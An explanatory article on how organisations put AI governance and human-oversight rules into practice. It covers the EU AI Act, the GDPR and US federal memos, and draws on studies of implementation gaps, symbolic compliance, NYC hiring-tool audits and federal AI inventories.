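# How organisations carry out AI governance and human oversight in practice

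## What the rules ask of organisations and what an implementation gap is

AI governance covers the laws, official directives and company policies that set out how organisations should build, buy and use artificial intelligence, and the work organisations do to follow them. The rules are similar across countries. They require organisations to list the AI systems they use, test them, protect them against attack, and keep people able to supervise and overrule them. Empirical research on AI governance examines what hospitals, public offices and companies do once the rules have been issued.

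Suppose a city office uses scoring software to help decide who gets housing benefit, and the law requires a person to review each recommendation before it takes effect. The software recommends a rejection. A clerk opens the case and clicks "confirm" four seconds later. The office has a written policy on human review, the clerk has completed the training, and the log records a human approval. Has the office done what the law requires?

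"Review" can mean that a person approved the result or that a person weighed the evidence. Somebody reading the log would probably say the application was reviewed, but the applicant would disagree because nobody looked at their payslips.

The company that sells the software is its provider, and the city office is a deployer. *Article 3* of the EU's 2024 AI Act, whose current text the European Commission publishes online, defines both terms. A provider develops an AI system, or pays someone else to, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. An office that builds and uses its own scoring tool is both a provider and a deployer.

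Human oversight means the arrangements that let people monitor an AI system, understand its output, and correct, overrule or stop it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, uses a narrower definition in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). That definition requires at least one human operator who actively monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The EDPS concentrates on real-time oversight because an operator can then still stop an output before it affects anyone.

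An implementation gap is the difference between what a rule requires and what organisations do under it. Its size depends on how one reads the rule. The office has no gap if the housing law only requires a person's approval, but an almost total one if the law requires someone to assess the file. A gap is not always a breach, because rules have exemptions, waivers and starting dates.

### Output, practice and outcome

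A study of the benefits office could check whether a document or a post exists (output), whether staff behave differently (practice), or whether applicants are better off (outcome).

Outputs are the easiest to check, often from outside the organisation. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, for instance, requires employers to publish a summary of a bias audit, which anyone can look for online. But an output can prove little about how people do the work. A commentary from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes compliance teams that point to an organisational chart as their evidence of human oversight. This is a practitioner's impression and doesn't show how common the practice is. Still, a chart can be accurate even if every clerk on it confirms each decision in four seconds. Researchers use the term symbolic compliance for policies and roles that signal obedience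 but change little in daily work.

Practice is harder to study because it requires logs, interviews or direct observation. A common measure is the override rate, the share of recommendations that human reviewers change or reject. The EDPS gives the example of HART, a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, and they frequently agreed with the tool. The EDPS interprets this as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence should raise doubt. That may be right, but officers would also agree frequently if the tool was usually right and they knew it, so frequent agreement alone does not establish automation bias.

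The rules are meant to achieve outcomes, and a study can establish those only by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades. Ofqual had an external advisory group, which is an output, but according to the EDPS the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. That figure shows how much was at stake, but not how much harm better oversight would have prevented, because teachers' predictions tend to be too high and some of the reductions might have stood after any review.

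The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" when active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" when the involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. These terms correspond only roughly to practice and outcome, because timing the clerks would show whether they were involved but not whether their involvement improved anything. Diligent review can even make results worse if reviewers overturn correct recommendations. The EDPS cites a warning from Rebecca Crootof and colleagues that combining people and machines can produce "the worst of both worlds", with human slowness and bias combined with algorithmic inflexibility.

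### The main duties

The AI Act places its oversight duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, policing and access to essential services. The provider's part is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. More specifically, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

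- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

The list covers only what overseers must be able to do. A provider can supply the override button and a warning about automation bias, and the clerk can ignore both. The article comes closest to prescribing conduct in its rule for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces), which requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities if they consider two checks disproportionate.

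The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk. Beyond that, they are free to organise their own resources. Neither article sets a maximum caseload or a minimum time per case, so the four-second click does not, on its face, breach either one. A regulator would have to argue that the clerk lacked the necessary support, or that nobody could effectively oversee a system at that speed.

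The AI Act requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that this focus on providers deals inadequately with design and context as causes of the bias. They also expect the duty to be difficult to enforce. Context matters in the benefits office, for example, because the provider can put a warning on the screen, but only the office decides how many files the clerk gets.

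The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. It names several attacks specific to AI. Data poisoning is tampering with the training data, model poisoning is tampering with a ready-made component of the model, and adversarial examples are inputs designed to make the model err.

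Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. Guidance that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018 requires the human involvement to be more than a token gesture, and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. If the clerk's four-second click is only a token gesture, the decision counts as solely automated. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision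 when a lender draws strongly on the score.

NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, covers organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and public administration. It does not single out AI, but it applies to AI systems that are part of these organisations' networks and information systems. The organisations must take proportionate security measures, including for their supply chains, and their management bodies must approve the measures and oversee how staff carry them out. After a significant incident, they must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and, normally, a final report within a month of that notification.

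*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), memorandum M-25-21 of the White House Office of Management and Budget, requires most US federal agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses every year and to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, people's rights, safety or access to services. The minimum practices are testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, operator training, human oversight, a route of appeal, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the AI function unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt.

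Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to a decision that a person genuinely reviews, so organisations have a reason to add a human reviewer and to overstate that person's role. M-25-21 does not create this incentive. Under the memo, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so adding a reviewer does not exempt the agency from any requirements.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

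Articles 14, 15 and 26 of the AI Act do not yet apply to anyone. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law usually known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them a few days before that date.

| From | What applies under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; a duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
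| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, for example for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images; marking of synthetic content by generators already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14, 15 and 26 for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing |
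| 2 August 2028 | The same articles for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

The amending law also relaxed the AI literacy duty. Organisations originally had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff were sufficiently AI literate. They now have to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

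A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. A private employer with an old, unchanged hiring tool might therefore never have to comply with Article 26 for that tool. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, which would apply to the benefits office if it bought its software today and left it unchanged.

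Lawmakers justified the delay by saying that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were all late. Member states should have designated their supervisory authorities by August 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the amendments passed in summer 2026, only a few had notified the Commission of a contact point, including Ireland, Italy and Latvia. So the first implementation gap under the AI Act's high-risk rules was in governments' own preparations to enforce them.

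A 2026 survey of "compliance" with Article 14 can only measure preparation, but a shortfall under the GDPR, NIS2 or M-25-21 can already be a breach. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, member states had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, and M-25-21 gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices.

### Where the idea comes from

The American legal scholar Roscoe Pound gave the problem its classic name in a 1910 article, "Law in Books and Law in Action". Pound opened with Tom Sawyer, who insists on digging a prisoner out with case-knives because that is how it happens in books. When this proves impossible, he switches to a pickaxe but keeps calling it a case-knife. Pound thought courts and officials similarly keep an old rule's wording while quietly doing something else. One of his examples was the "third degree", harsh police questioning that continued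 despite a formal right not to incriminate oneself. An office does much the same when it logs a four-second click as a "review".

Pound was mostly writing about courts and police. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky applied the question to government programmes in *Implementation* (1973), which followed a federal scheme to create jobs in Oakland, California, through public works. Washington had committed about $23 million and hardly anyone opposed the aim, yet years later most of the money was unspent and few of the jobs existed. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 decision points that required 70 separate agreements. If each agreement independently has a 95 per cent chance of being reached, the chance of reaching all 70 is 0.95^70, or under 3 per cent. Even at 99 per cent each, it is only about 50 per cent. These results depend heavily on the assumption of independence, and Elinor Bowen objected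 in 1982 that officials try again after a refusal and that one agreement makes the next more likely. The calculation still shows how a programme can fail without anyone acting in bad faith. An oversight rule also depends on many parties, from standards bodies and national authorities to the provider, the purchasing department and the clerk's manager.

Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) starts instead with the clerk. It is about teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public, have too many cases and too little time, and exercise discretion that nobody can fully supervise. Lipsky claimed that the routines and shortcuts they invent to cope effectively become the policy, whatever the statute says. On this account, the four-second click is how a clerk with two hundred files waiting gets through the day, and it need not come from bad faith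 or ignorance.

Software complicates Lipsky's account. In 2002, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis used the examples of Dutch student grants and traffic fines to argue that automation had moved much of this discretion from front-desk staff to the people who design the systems. If they are right, researchers who watch only the clerk will miss part of the decision. They should also find out who chose the score at which the software recommends a rejection.

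## How legal text becomes internal policy and job duties

The person who set the rejection score in the benefits office probably worked from a project ticket and never opened the AI Act. Lawyers decide what the Act requires, managers write a policy and name someone to own it, engineers receive tasks, and somebody marks the tasks as done. Each of them works from the previous person's version, so a requirement can change substantially without anyone disobeying it.

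### A logging rule on its way to the engineers

Researchers rarely see this whole chain, because companies seldom let outsiders watch their development teams. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) avoided this problem in *Engaged AI Governance* by using insider action research, in which a member of an organisation tries to change it and studies the attempt. Jarvers was the AI governance officer of a start-up that makes training and work-support software for industry, with about ten people in development and related roles. None of its products counted as high-risk under the AI Act, but management wanted to prepare.

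One of the rules they prepared for was Article 12, which requires high-risk systems to record events automatically so that people can identify risks and monitor the systems after they are sold.

The first step was to interpret the Act. Jarvers had already consulted legal scholars and condensed ten parts of it, including Article 12, into 14 requirements. Article 12 became "Logging System", which was short enough for the engineers to discuss but left out the article's conditions and sub-clauses. Jarvers also set aside duties that fell mainly on management or outside assessors. Even after these cuts, one participant complained that the requirements "could mean everything and nothing".

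The start-up already had policies because it held a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. That certificate covers how an organisation runs its AI work, but not what each product must record under Article 12. A company can promise traceability in a policy, pass certification, and still have no engineer who knows what the product must log. Company surveys that count written policies do not measure whether staff know how to carry them out.

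When a requirement has an owner, someone is responsible for following it up, but everyone else can stop thinking about it. Before the study, AI governance at the start-up consisted mostly of what Jarvers knew and documents that colleagues rarely opened.

In November 2025, eight of those colleagues (three AI engineers, four developers and a product owner) met for 90 minutes, the most time management would pay for. They listed what they already did about each requirement, proposed further steps, and ranked these by impact and effort. Jarvers and the chief technology officer then turned the results into a 12-month plan, with tickets in the software the team uses for its ordinary work.

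At this stage the developers also wanted to use logging to trace errors that customers had described badly, a purpose that isn't in Article 12. Two of them spent about 32 working hours installing Langfuse, an open-source tool that records a language model's inputs and outputs. When they ran into a problem on the first day, the chief technology officer gave them only one more day because a customer delivery was due.

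The tool worked and the engineers had completed their task, but by the researchers' own assessment they had only partly implemented Article 12. Langfuse recorded which customer organisation had used the system, but not which person. This was not a problem for the start-up, because Article 12 requires the identity of the people who verify results only for remote biometric identification, which the start-up doesn't sell. In the benefits office, however, the same set-up would record that the office confirmed a rejection but not which clerk did it, and a ticket marked "done" would not reveal the omission.

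*From Obligation to Specification* (Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with ten experts, mostly in Germany, and 15 survey answers from people who work on AI requirements, development or compliance. Many other organisations seem to lack a systematic way to record which obligations apply, pass legal changes on to projects, or trace a requirement through to the evidence that someone has met it, though the survey is too small to show how common this is. Failing to pass on legal changes matters more than usual at the moment because lawmakers moved the main deadlines only days before they were due, and engineers need to know about the change.

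Published guidance varies in how useful it is. *Implementing AI Governance* (Khan, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2026) compared academic writing with practitioners' reports. It found that academics tended to write about principles and the period before deployment, while practitioners more often covered policies, controls and oversight after deployment.

### Which requirements developers took seriously

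Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos found three patterns in how the team responded to requirements. In *convergence*, a requirement matched something the developers already wanted. In *existing practice*, the developers judged that they already met the requirement. In *disconnection*, they saw the requirement as extra work with no clear benefit to the product or its users. The researchers followed one task of each kind for eight weeks.

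| Pattern | Task | Working time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Install logging software | About 32 hours | Developers use it to trace customers' errors; it partly meets Article 12 |
| Existing practice | Check that users know they are dealing with AI | About 2 hours | No change to the product; one new file documents the check |
| Disconnection | Draw diagrams of the system's architecture | About 8 hours | Developers see negligible value beyond compliance; the diagrams cover part of the required documentation |

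Only three of the 14 requirements fell clearly under disconnection: technical documentation, formal risk management and data governance. The developers looked for risks whenever they debugged or reviewed code, but they regarded the formal, auditable process as something for auditors. The team used other companies' models and trained none of its own, so it struggled to work out what the data governance article required of it. Small companies were still waiting for the simplified documentation template promised in the Act, and any documents they wrote in the meantime might not fit it.

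Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos conclude that developers engage with a rule when they can see that it serves users or themselves, and comply only as a formality when it seems to serve only inspectors. That is plausible, and it would mean that the documentation inspectors depend on is the part of the work developers care about least.

The "existing practice" group deserves more scepticism than it gets in the paper. It included human oversight, for which the team's first task was to document the current design with screenshots and workflow diagrams. The design may well be good, but this documentation wouldn't establish that, since the benefits office could also use a screenshot of its "confirm" button to claim that it already has human oversight.

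The evidence is thin in other ways too. The study covered one willing company that was already certified and faced no legal deadline for most of the requirements. Participants put their names on questionnaires that went to a colleague whose job was to make governance succeed. Two wrote that they now found the rules less of a nuisance, but they may have said so to please that colleague. Their answer to another question was less flattering and so perhaps more trustworthy: even after the workshop, seven of the eight agreed that governance competes with product quality for time and resources.

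### Does law change the work or only the paperwork?

Long before anyone regulated AI, sociologists had explained why organisations' formal structures often have little to do with how people actually work. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that many departments, programmes and procedures exist because the outside world expects them, whereas the usual explanation was that they coordinate complicated work. Laws, public opinion, professional training and courts' ideas of negligence all shape these shared expectations, which Meyer and Rowan called "myths". An organisation that conforms to them gains legitimacy and resources whether or not its procedures work.

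Following a formal policy can get in the way of the work, so organisations keep the policy but let daily practice depart from it, which sociologists call decoupling. Suppose a careful review in the benefits office takes 20 minutes and 200 files are waiting. Reviewing them all would take one clerk about 67 hours. The office can't spare the hours, and it can't drop the review policy without looking irresponsible, so it keeps the policy and lets the clerk click through each file in four seconds. It also avoids checking the clerk's work too closely. Meyer and Rowan wrote that "a logic of confidence and good faith" takes the place of inspection. In this office, everyone assumes that the clerk reviews the files because the clerk has had the training.

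Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, extended this account to the courts. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it. *Organizations and Law*, a Talking About Organizations podcast guide to Edelman's 1992 article, explains that employers had to work out what the word meant and measure their own compliance. They set up grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies. Edelman also argued that judges came to treat such structures as evidence of compliance, so the regulated companies helped define the law that regulated them, a process known as legal endogeneity. If a court accepts a policy as proof of compliance, the employer has little reason to make it more than symbolic.

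Edelman and colleagues tested the claim in *When Organizations Rule* (2011) with a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of such structures that an employer had not discriminated. They did so most often when the plaintiff had little power and when the legal theory required them to rule on something inside the organisation that nobody could observe. Linda Krieger, Rachel Best and Edelman found in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (2015) that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on the structures uncritically. Some of those employers may have deserved to win, since a company with a working grievance procedure may also discriminate less, but that would not so easily explain the change in judges' reasoning over time.

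Human oversight of AI could well develop the same way, because a judge cannot observe whether a clerk really weighed a file. No court has had to decide this under Article 14 or 26 of the AI Act, since neither applies yet. But part of what Edelman described is openly written into the Act. The Act presumes that a system meets its requirements if the provider follows the official European standards for them, and industry representatives sit on the committees that write those standards.

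Privacy law is the closest thing to a test of these ideas, and two groups of researchers interpreted it in opposite ways. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, in "Privacy on the Books and on the Ground" (2011), interviewed American chief privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders. US privacy law was patchy and vague, so Edelman's theory would predict compliance structures with little substance. They instead found officers with real influence over company strategy. They argued that the vagueness helped, because a company that could not satisfy the regulator with a checklist, and that had to tell customers about data breaches, needed someone with judgement and had to listen to that person.

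The legal scholar Ari Waldman studied employees lower in the hierarchy, including engineers, lawyers and lower-ranking privacy staff, most fully in *Industry Unbound* (2021). Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer summarise his argument in *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024). They write that companies limit privacy staff's involvement in products, and that extensive documentation replaces actual protection. Waldman argues that many of these employees believe in privacy, but that the organisation uses their work for its own ends.

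The researchers probably disagree largely because they interviewed different people. A chief privacy officer can influence the board while the company's engineers have never heard of the privacy strategy. Admired officers are also the most likely to have influence and to report it. Interviews with them show that a strong role is possible, while Waldman's interviews show that a strong role at the top may not affect the product. Neither set of interviews shows how often either happens.

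None of the four accounts fits the start-up perfectly. The start-up put the logging rule into practice, which would not have happened under complete decoupling. But Jarvers's solitary work before the workshop is much what Waldman would expect, and the documentation tasks resemble the ceremony Meyer and Rowan describe. Perhaps decoupling is better understood as a property of particular requirements than of whole organisations. If so, researchers would do better to follow a few requirements from start to finish than to measure a company's overall "maturity".

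### What a governance role needs in order to matter

Organisations usually put someone in charge of AI governance, but that person often lacks the power to approve or veto AI systems. *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?* (2026) reports a survey of senior managers at 351 organisations in six world regions. Of the 285 who described the authority of their organisation's main AI governance role, 58 (20 per cent) said it could approve or veto AI systems. Another 113 (40 per cent) called it advisory but influential, 56 said it was limited to documentation and compliance, 39 called it symbolic, and 19 were not sure. Of the 282 who answered a question about whom the role reported to, 79 did not know.

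There are reasons to doubt these figures. The survey's breakdown implies that only about 214 organisations had a formal AI governance role, so roughly 70 of the answers about authority came from organisations that had reported no such role. Some respondents may have had an informal arrangement in mind. The paper also puts a quarter of the sample in a "symbolic governance" group, but two-thirds of that group had no formal role. Organisations in the group without any roles rated their governance as more mature, on average, than those in the "operational" group, where nearly all had one. The researchers looked for organisations with public signs of AI use or governance, including job advertisements for governance posts, so the survey probably overstates how common such roles are.

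Ahlawat and colleagues show in more detail what happens to a role without authority. In 2023 they interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight US technology companies. These employees had far more control over measuring problems than over fixing them, because a fix takes up a product team's time and that team decides whether to make it, while measuring disrupts nobody. One applied scientist was brought in three months before a major launch and told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think," even though the company had well-defined ethics guidelines and a formal release procedure.

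A budget matters for a similar reason. An ethics team that has its own engineers can offer to make the change. Otherwise, it can only ask the product team to spend time on it. The ethics team also has to keep its staff. Several interviewees lost their jobs in layoffs before or after the interviews, and one had taken over some of a dismissed colleague's work as a volunteer.

Product teams responded to arguments about regulation and product quality, and usually put off problems that fitted neither. At the start-up, by contrast, requirements with only a legal purpose came last, possibly because nobody could yet fine the company for ignoring them.

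Beulen and Dans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance Mechanisms*, interviewed 23 chief data officers or their equivalents in 2025 and held a workshop with 31. The interviewees generally favoured an AI steering committee to decide on investments and check compliance, and a "model owner" on the business side who answers for each model's development, validation and upkeep. One said that having no formal model owner at their organisation slowed decisions about priorities. Some worried that committees would become slow and bureaucratic, and one objected that collective responsibility leaves no individual to blame.

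That objection seems worth taking seriously, since a committee can approve a system that none of its members understands. The rest is expert opinion. Beulen and Dans drew the interviewees from their own professional network, asked whether organisations were "benefiting" from steering committees, and did not compare organisations with and without them.

Better evidence that roles can work comes from outside AI. In "Best Practices or Best Guesses?" (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly followed 708 private US workplaces from 1971 to 2002 to see which diversity measures preceded an increase in women and Black people in management. Diversity training and evaluations of managers did little by themselves. Assigning responsibility to particular people, through affirmative action plans, committees or dedicated staff, had the broadest effects, and training worked better where this had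 been done. Employers chose their own measures, so those that assigned responsibility might have been more committed and done better anyway. Still, unlike the AI studies, this one measured an outcome, the makeup of management, and did not rely on what the responsible staff thought of their own work.

The most promising arrangement Ahlawat and colleagues describe within AI companies is a compulsory review before release. At one company, the ethics team first ran a voluntary process and spent its time "banging on virtual doors". Once leadership made the review compulsory, product teams expected it alongside their privacy and security checks and had to think about possible harms beforehand. Reviewers could demand essential changes before launch and schedule others for later. But a formal procedure can still fail when management has already fixed the launch date, as the launch with three months'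 notice shows.

Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials at three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency. Only one knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority over AI specifically. The units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility did most of the AI oversight. They were separate from the projects and could block them. The agencies seem to have gone beyond the GDPR in letting data protection units do this, because the GDPR gives data protection officers the tasks of advising and monitoring but no power of veto.

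Project teams went to these units when something triggered an approval, such as a new type of data or a move from trial to internal use. After approval, governance largely stopped until the next trigger. Several interviewees described the relationship as adversarial, with long rounds of revision before a project could go ahead. Some reported "self-censorship", cutting a project down before the compliance unit saw it. It is unclear from the interviews whether teams dropped risky parts, as the veto is meant to make them do, dropped useful parts, or learned to describe projects in ways that attracted fewer questions.

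Officials who had worked in mixed teams, where compliance specialists helped run the project, reported more successful projects and less friction. All six had taken a course on AI in the public sector that Schmitz coordinated, so they were probably keener on AI than most of their colleagues. Agencies may also try mixed teams first on projects where people already get along, which could partly explain the better results.

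## How organisations decide which systems the rules cover

Some of the German officials described scaling back a project before the compliance unit saw it. A team can save itself far more work by concluding that the rule does not apply to its system. If the benefits office decides that its scoring software is not high-risk under the AI Act, the Act does not require it to train the clerk, keep the logs or monitor the results. Only other laws, such as the GDPR, then apply to the four-second click.

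An early decision that the rules don't cover a system can remove every later duty, and it takes little effort to make. The organisation that would have to carry out those duties usually makes the decision, often before anyone has used the system and sometimes without telling anyone outside. The decision also distorts measurement, because an organisation with no covered systems has, on paper, no gap between what the rules require and what it does.

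### New York City's test for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias by sex and race within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit, and notify candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool.

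*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the official guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explains that the law covers tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, help to make employment decisions, and "substantially assist" or replace human discretion. Screening counts as an employment decision, so the law can apply even when a person makes the final choice. The law doesn't cover software that searches a bank of CVs or invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job, but anyone the software passes over may never hear of the vacancy.

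Under the city's rules, a tool substantially assists a decision if the employer does one of these things with its score, ranking or classification:

- relies on it alone;
- gives it more weight than any other criterion;
- uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including people's decisions.

Suppose two employers license the same scoring tool. The first counts the score for 40 per cent of the decision and the interview and CV for 30 per cent each, so it needs an audit. The second counts the interview for 40 per cent and the score and CV for 30 per cent each, so it doesn't need one as long as the score never overrules anything. If the tool is biased, the same applicant could be rejected for both jobs because of it but receive a notice from only one employer.

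Coverage depends on whether the score has the largest weight, and hardly at all on how large that weight is. When an employer uses two criteria, a score that counts for 49 per cent is outside the law. When it uses ten, a score that counts for 19 per cent is covered if the other nine count for 9 per cent each. Many employers probably couldn't state their weights. A recruiter who glances at a score before opening the CV may not know how much it affected the decision.

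### Why a missing audit report proves little

For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers at Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute tried to find out how many employers complied. They trained 155 students to search as job seekers would. In October and November 2023, the students checked company websites, LinkedIn and Indeed for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list made up largely of organisations that hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for employers such as warehouses or restaurants.

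They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published a report and 12 a notice.

It is tempting to conclude that about 95 per cent of the employers broke the law. The researchers declined to do so, because an employer without a visible report or notice might:

- use no automated hiring tool;
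- use one without knowing about the law;
- have decided that its tool is outside the law;
- still be looking for an auditor, or waiting for one;
- have completed an audit but kept it private to reduce its legal risk;
- have sent its notices to applicants by email or post;
- have published the documents somewhere the students couldn't find them.

Only some of these employers would be breaking the law. Outsiders cannot tell whether the rule applies to a given employer, so nobody can treat the missing evidence as non-compliance. The researchers call this situation null compliance. The term describes what the public knows, not whether an employer is in fact covered or complying.

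The share of the 391 employers that the law covered is unknown. If it was *s*, and all 18 reports came from covered employers, then the proportion of covered employers with a published report was 18 ÷ (391 × *s*).

| Share of employers covered | Number covered | Published an audit report (18 employers) | Published both documents (11 employers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 391 | 5% | 3% |
| 60% | 235 | 8% | 5% |
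| 30% | 117 | 15% | 9% |
| 10% | 39 | 46% | 28% |

The same 18 reports could mean that hardly any covered employers published an audit, or that nearly half did. To narrow this range much, researchers would need to know which tools each employer uses and how much weight it gives them, because searching more websites would barely help.

The calculated rates could also be too high or too low. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that the law did not cover its tool. If several of the 18 published voluntarily, the true rates are lower than those in the table. Audits that the students did not find would make the true rates higher, and the researchers received two of these when they emailed employers.

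Of the 26 employers that replied to these emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. If the same proportion held across the sample, the law would cover about 12 per cent of it, or 45 employers, and about 40 per cent of those would have published a report. Twenty-six replies are too few to rely on, and the estimate depends on employers' own view of whether the law covers them, which is what outsiders need to check. One of the other three employers used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. It would have no audit report to show, even though it complied with the law.

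Employers also have a reason to stay silent. The city can fine them $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which the researchers put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A published audit that shows unequal selection rates could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs much more. Auditors told researchers in a related study that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it, and nearly all the published audits looked favourable. The city waits for complaints, but applicants can hardly complain about a tool they don't know exists. State auditors later criticised the city's reliance on complaints.

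The researchers would define coverage by a system's purpose. Any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking would count, however the employer said it was used, so both employers in the example above would need an audit. One drawback is that relying less on a doubtful score, which may be worth encouraging, would no longer free an employer from any duties.

The EU's AI Act falls between the two approaches. Article 6 treats hiring as a high-risk purpose but lets a provider conclude that its system is not high-risk if, for example, the system only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must document this assessment, and a hiring system that profiles people is always high-risk. Because the provider assesses the system for its intended purpose, two employers who use it for that purpose should have the same duties.

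### Federal agencies and their lists of AI uses

Outsiders could more easily check how organisations decide which systems the rules cover if organisations had to publish every AI system they used, including those they considered exempt. US federal agencies come closest to this, with yearly inventories of their AI uses. A 2020 executive order first required agencies to publish these inventories, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law.

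At first, many agencies published nothing. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, divided two executive orders and the AI in Government Act of 2020 into 45 requirements. In late 2022 they searched for public evidence that the government had carried out each one, giving agencies the benefit of the doubt where the wording was ambiguous. They could verify fewer than 40 per cent. Their detailed count was lower, at 11 requirements, or about a quarter. Agencies had missed the deadline for seven others, and for most of the rest the public evidence did not show whether the requirement had been met.

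Lawrence and colleagues, like the New York researchers, could not tell whether an agency with no published inventory had failed to comply. They identified 220 agencies and sub-agencies that the order might cover, and 168 of these (76 per cent) had published no inventory. Some of the 168 may have had no AI to list, and the order didn't make clear whether such agencies had to say so.

They addressed this with an earlier report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. Its researchers had searched for AI across the government independently of any inventory and found it at 49 of the agencies. Of these, 23 (47 per cent) had published no inventory. A few may have stopped using AI or had uses that the order exempted. Even so, a missing list from an agency with known AI use is much stronger evidence of a gap than a missing audit from an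 employer that may have no hiring software.

The published inventories were also uneven. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration listed 36 uses, mostly for scientific research. Customs and Border Protection left out a system that recognises travellers' faces, although it had built a public website about the system. The housing department said it had no relevant AI, but the earlier report had found some.

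Lawrence and colleagues mainly blame a lack of expertise, staff and committed leadership, and vague instructions about which agencies and technologies the orders covered. They acknowledge that agencies may also have doubted whether orders from late in a presidency would last. Several agencies published inventories or explanations after the first findings came out in December 2022, so at least some of the delay was probably due more to priorities than to capacity. In a later review of civilian agencies, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recommended that 15 of them add missing information to their inventories and bring the data into line with the guidance.

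### How fast federal AI use is growing

The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses, and agencies labelled 445 of them (12 per cent) high-impact. It includes pilots, planned systems and retired ones, but excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

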